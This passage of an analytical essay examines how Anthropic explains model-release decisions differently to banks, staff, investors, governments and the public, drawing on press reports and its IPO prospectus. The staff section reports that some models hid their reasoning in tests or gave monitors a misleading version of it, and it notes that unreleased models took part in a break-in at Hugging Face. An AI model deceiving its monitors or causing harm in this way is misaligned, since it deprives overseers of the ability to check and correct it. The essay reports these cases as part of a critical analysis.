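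In May, smaller American banks still did not have access to Mythos. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), a handful of the largest lenders were using the model and finding hundreds or thousands of less serious flaws, some of which Mythos could combine into a serious one. These lenders fixed some flaws within days, where repairs might previously have waited weeks, and shared their findings with smaller banks. Anthropic gave companies outside the programme general security advice and pointed them to Claude Security, a scanning tool available to more organisations.

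Smaller banks also faced a price barrier. At Anthropic's prices, a security scan that used a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens would cost $37,500 with Mythos Preview and $7,500 with Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. Mike Krieger of Anthropic told Reuters that the company had considered both safety and business needs when setting its prices. A small bank could reasonably ask whether safety or business needs were keeping it out. If Anthropic had published its criteria for choosing banks separately from its prices, the bank would have known whether to improve its security or find more money.

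### Staff

Employees' objections to releasing a model are worth hearing because employees know more about it than most outsiders and often own shares that could gain value from its release. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios on doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates.

According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning in tests or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

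An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security.

Anthropic's reply came closer to addressing the fear about profits. The delay is stronger evidence than the promise because it required a greater sacrifice, though outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and what it cost to judge how much stronger.

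Many of these employees think that withholding a model from the public solves only part of the problem, at best. Unreleased models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so a model can do damage before it is released. Employees who worry about this will ask how the company trains and uses a model internally, which an announcement about public access may not mention. One proposal is for developers to keep their strongest models private and sell products that use them. That would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would leave the danger inside the company and concentrate more power there.

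Axios's report doesn't show what share of the staff agree. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and some of Axios's sources worked for neither company. Readers also can't examine the motives of anonymous sources. But like Helen Toner when she criticised OpenAI, employees who speak out may have something to lose, which makes them easier to believe.

Some politicians wanted to hear from the employees directly rather than through the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

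### Investors

Investors gain when a model sells and lose when a developer withholds it or has to pay for the harm it causes. Anthropic addressed them in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In the version published on 26 October 2026, 93 of the 335 pages were about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The earlier prospectus from SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages on risks.

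In some ways, Anthropic told investors the same thing it had told the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that people within the organisation shared this concern. But Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, and an investor who reads that AI "could" be catastrophic might imagine a much lower probability.

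Anthropic also told investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might judge wrongly (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Earlier, when it released Fable 5 in June, it told customers it was confident in the safeguards. The two statements are compatible, but customers heard mostly about the confidence.

The contrast is sharper on speed. In September Amodei published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of the most advanced models. Ten days later, Wang and Soni (2026) point out in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. In a draft of the prospectus they reviewed that month, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

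The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together but will not slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus this way. He also thinks that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that it mentions existential risk only briefly because Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company.

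Some of the pressure to release models is financial. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. Readers will learn more about what withholding a model costs Anthropic from these statements than from most safety announcements.

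The risk warnings are harder to interpret. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how much the company's executives worry about any one danger.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus includes harm to other people only when it might cost the company money. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harm to everyone else and on whether the people who supervise AI have the time and authority to overrule it.

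Investors seemed to care more about growth than about extinction. Yeni Şafak attributes a fall in Anthropic's expected value, from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion, to slowing growth and competition. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* says analysts may consider Anthropic too slow if a competitor releases a stronger model first. Unhappy investors can sell their shares, but they could not easily force the company to hurry, because the founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters.

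### When audiences compare notes

Giving each group different information is often just good communication. A bank needs to know which software to repair, and a shareholder needs to know what the company earns. Few people would read Anthropic's 240,000-word filing to find the part that concerns them.

Giving groups different reasons becomes a problem when the reasons can't all be true, or when one group would change its mind after reading what another was told. Suppose Larkfield tells hospitals it restricted Heron to keep attackers out, and tells investors the restriction supports a high price. Both statements may be true, but a hospital that reads about the price in a prospectus may think Larkfield less honest, as the students in Terwel's study did of energy companies that mentioned only the environment. If Larkfield also promises hospitals wider access within six months while telling investors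 to expect three more years of fees from the forty security firms, it is misleading hospitals, investors or both.

Anthropic also gives different audiences different reasons for safety. It told the public that withholding Mythos Preview would protect the world's software, and told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. The argument to investors isn't dishonest, but it gives them no reason to support caution when caution is unprofitable.

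A more serious charge is that Anthropic describes the danger itself differently to different audiences. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that it talks about the dangers of superhuman AI in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists when it meets government officials. Outsiders can't easily check this because the meetings are private. If the allegation is true, the officials who could act on the warning are getting a weaker version than the public.

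Developers can't count on giving different groups different reasons, because the groups overlap. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, and many of its employees own shares. Journalists also compare a company's statements within days. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the website The State of AI argued that the company would give opponents an admission to use in court if it described the danger as its own staff did, but that if it played the danger down, a named employee would be on record contradicting it.

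Anthropic acknowledged the problem by warning investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. The threat of lawsuits makes it harder for a company to tell investors one thing and the public another, but it may also lead the company to say less to everyone.

PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* argues that a company that presents itself as in control commits itself to meeting that standard with every audience, so reports that someone had used Mythos without permission damaged the company's claim to control as well as its security. Larkfield could reduce this risk by publishing one full statement of its reasons, including the commercial ones, and basing every shorter version on it.

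A single honest statement would still not satisfy everyone, because some of the demands conflict. Investors want frequent releases, while most of the public favours slower ones. Each bank that gets access to a model is also another place the model could leak from.

| Group | Reason it usually hears | What it asks for | How it has responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The model is safe enough, or too dangerous to release | Time for careful checks | Most Americans in one poll backed a slowdown, and just over half said it would raise their trust |
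| Users | The new model is better | Working access, clear limits and prices, and continued use of older models | Complaints rose when users could not get what the developer had shown, or lost a model they relied on |
| Researchers | Openness could help attackers | Test results, methods and access for study | Some criticised missing evidence, but how many agree is unclear |
| Excluded banks | Selected defenders need a head start | Access on equal terms | Germany's central bank chief accepted the danger but disputed the exclusion |
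| Governments | Confidential details of risks and safeguards | Early testing, and a say in who gets access | The US approved some releases and blocked others |
| Staff | The company will slow down if necessary | Safety during training and internal use, and proof that profit won't decide | Some told reporters that they doubted their executives |
| Investors | Safety protects the business, and releases will continue | Growth and a full list of risks | Many seemed to worry more about slowing growth than about catastrophe |
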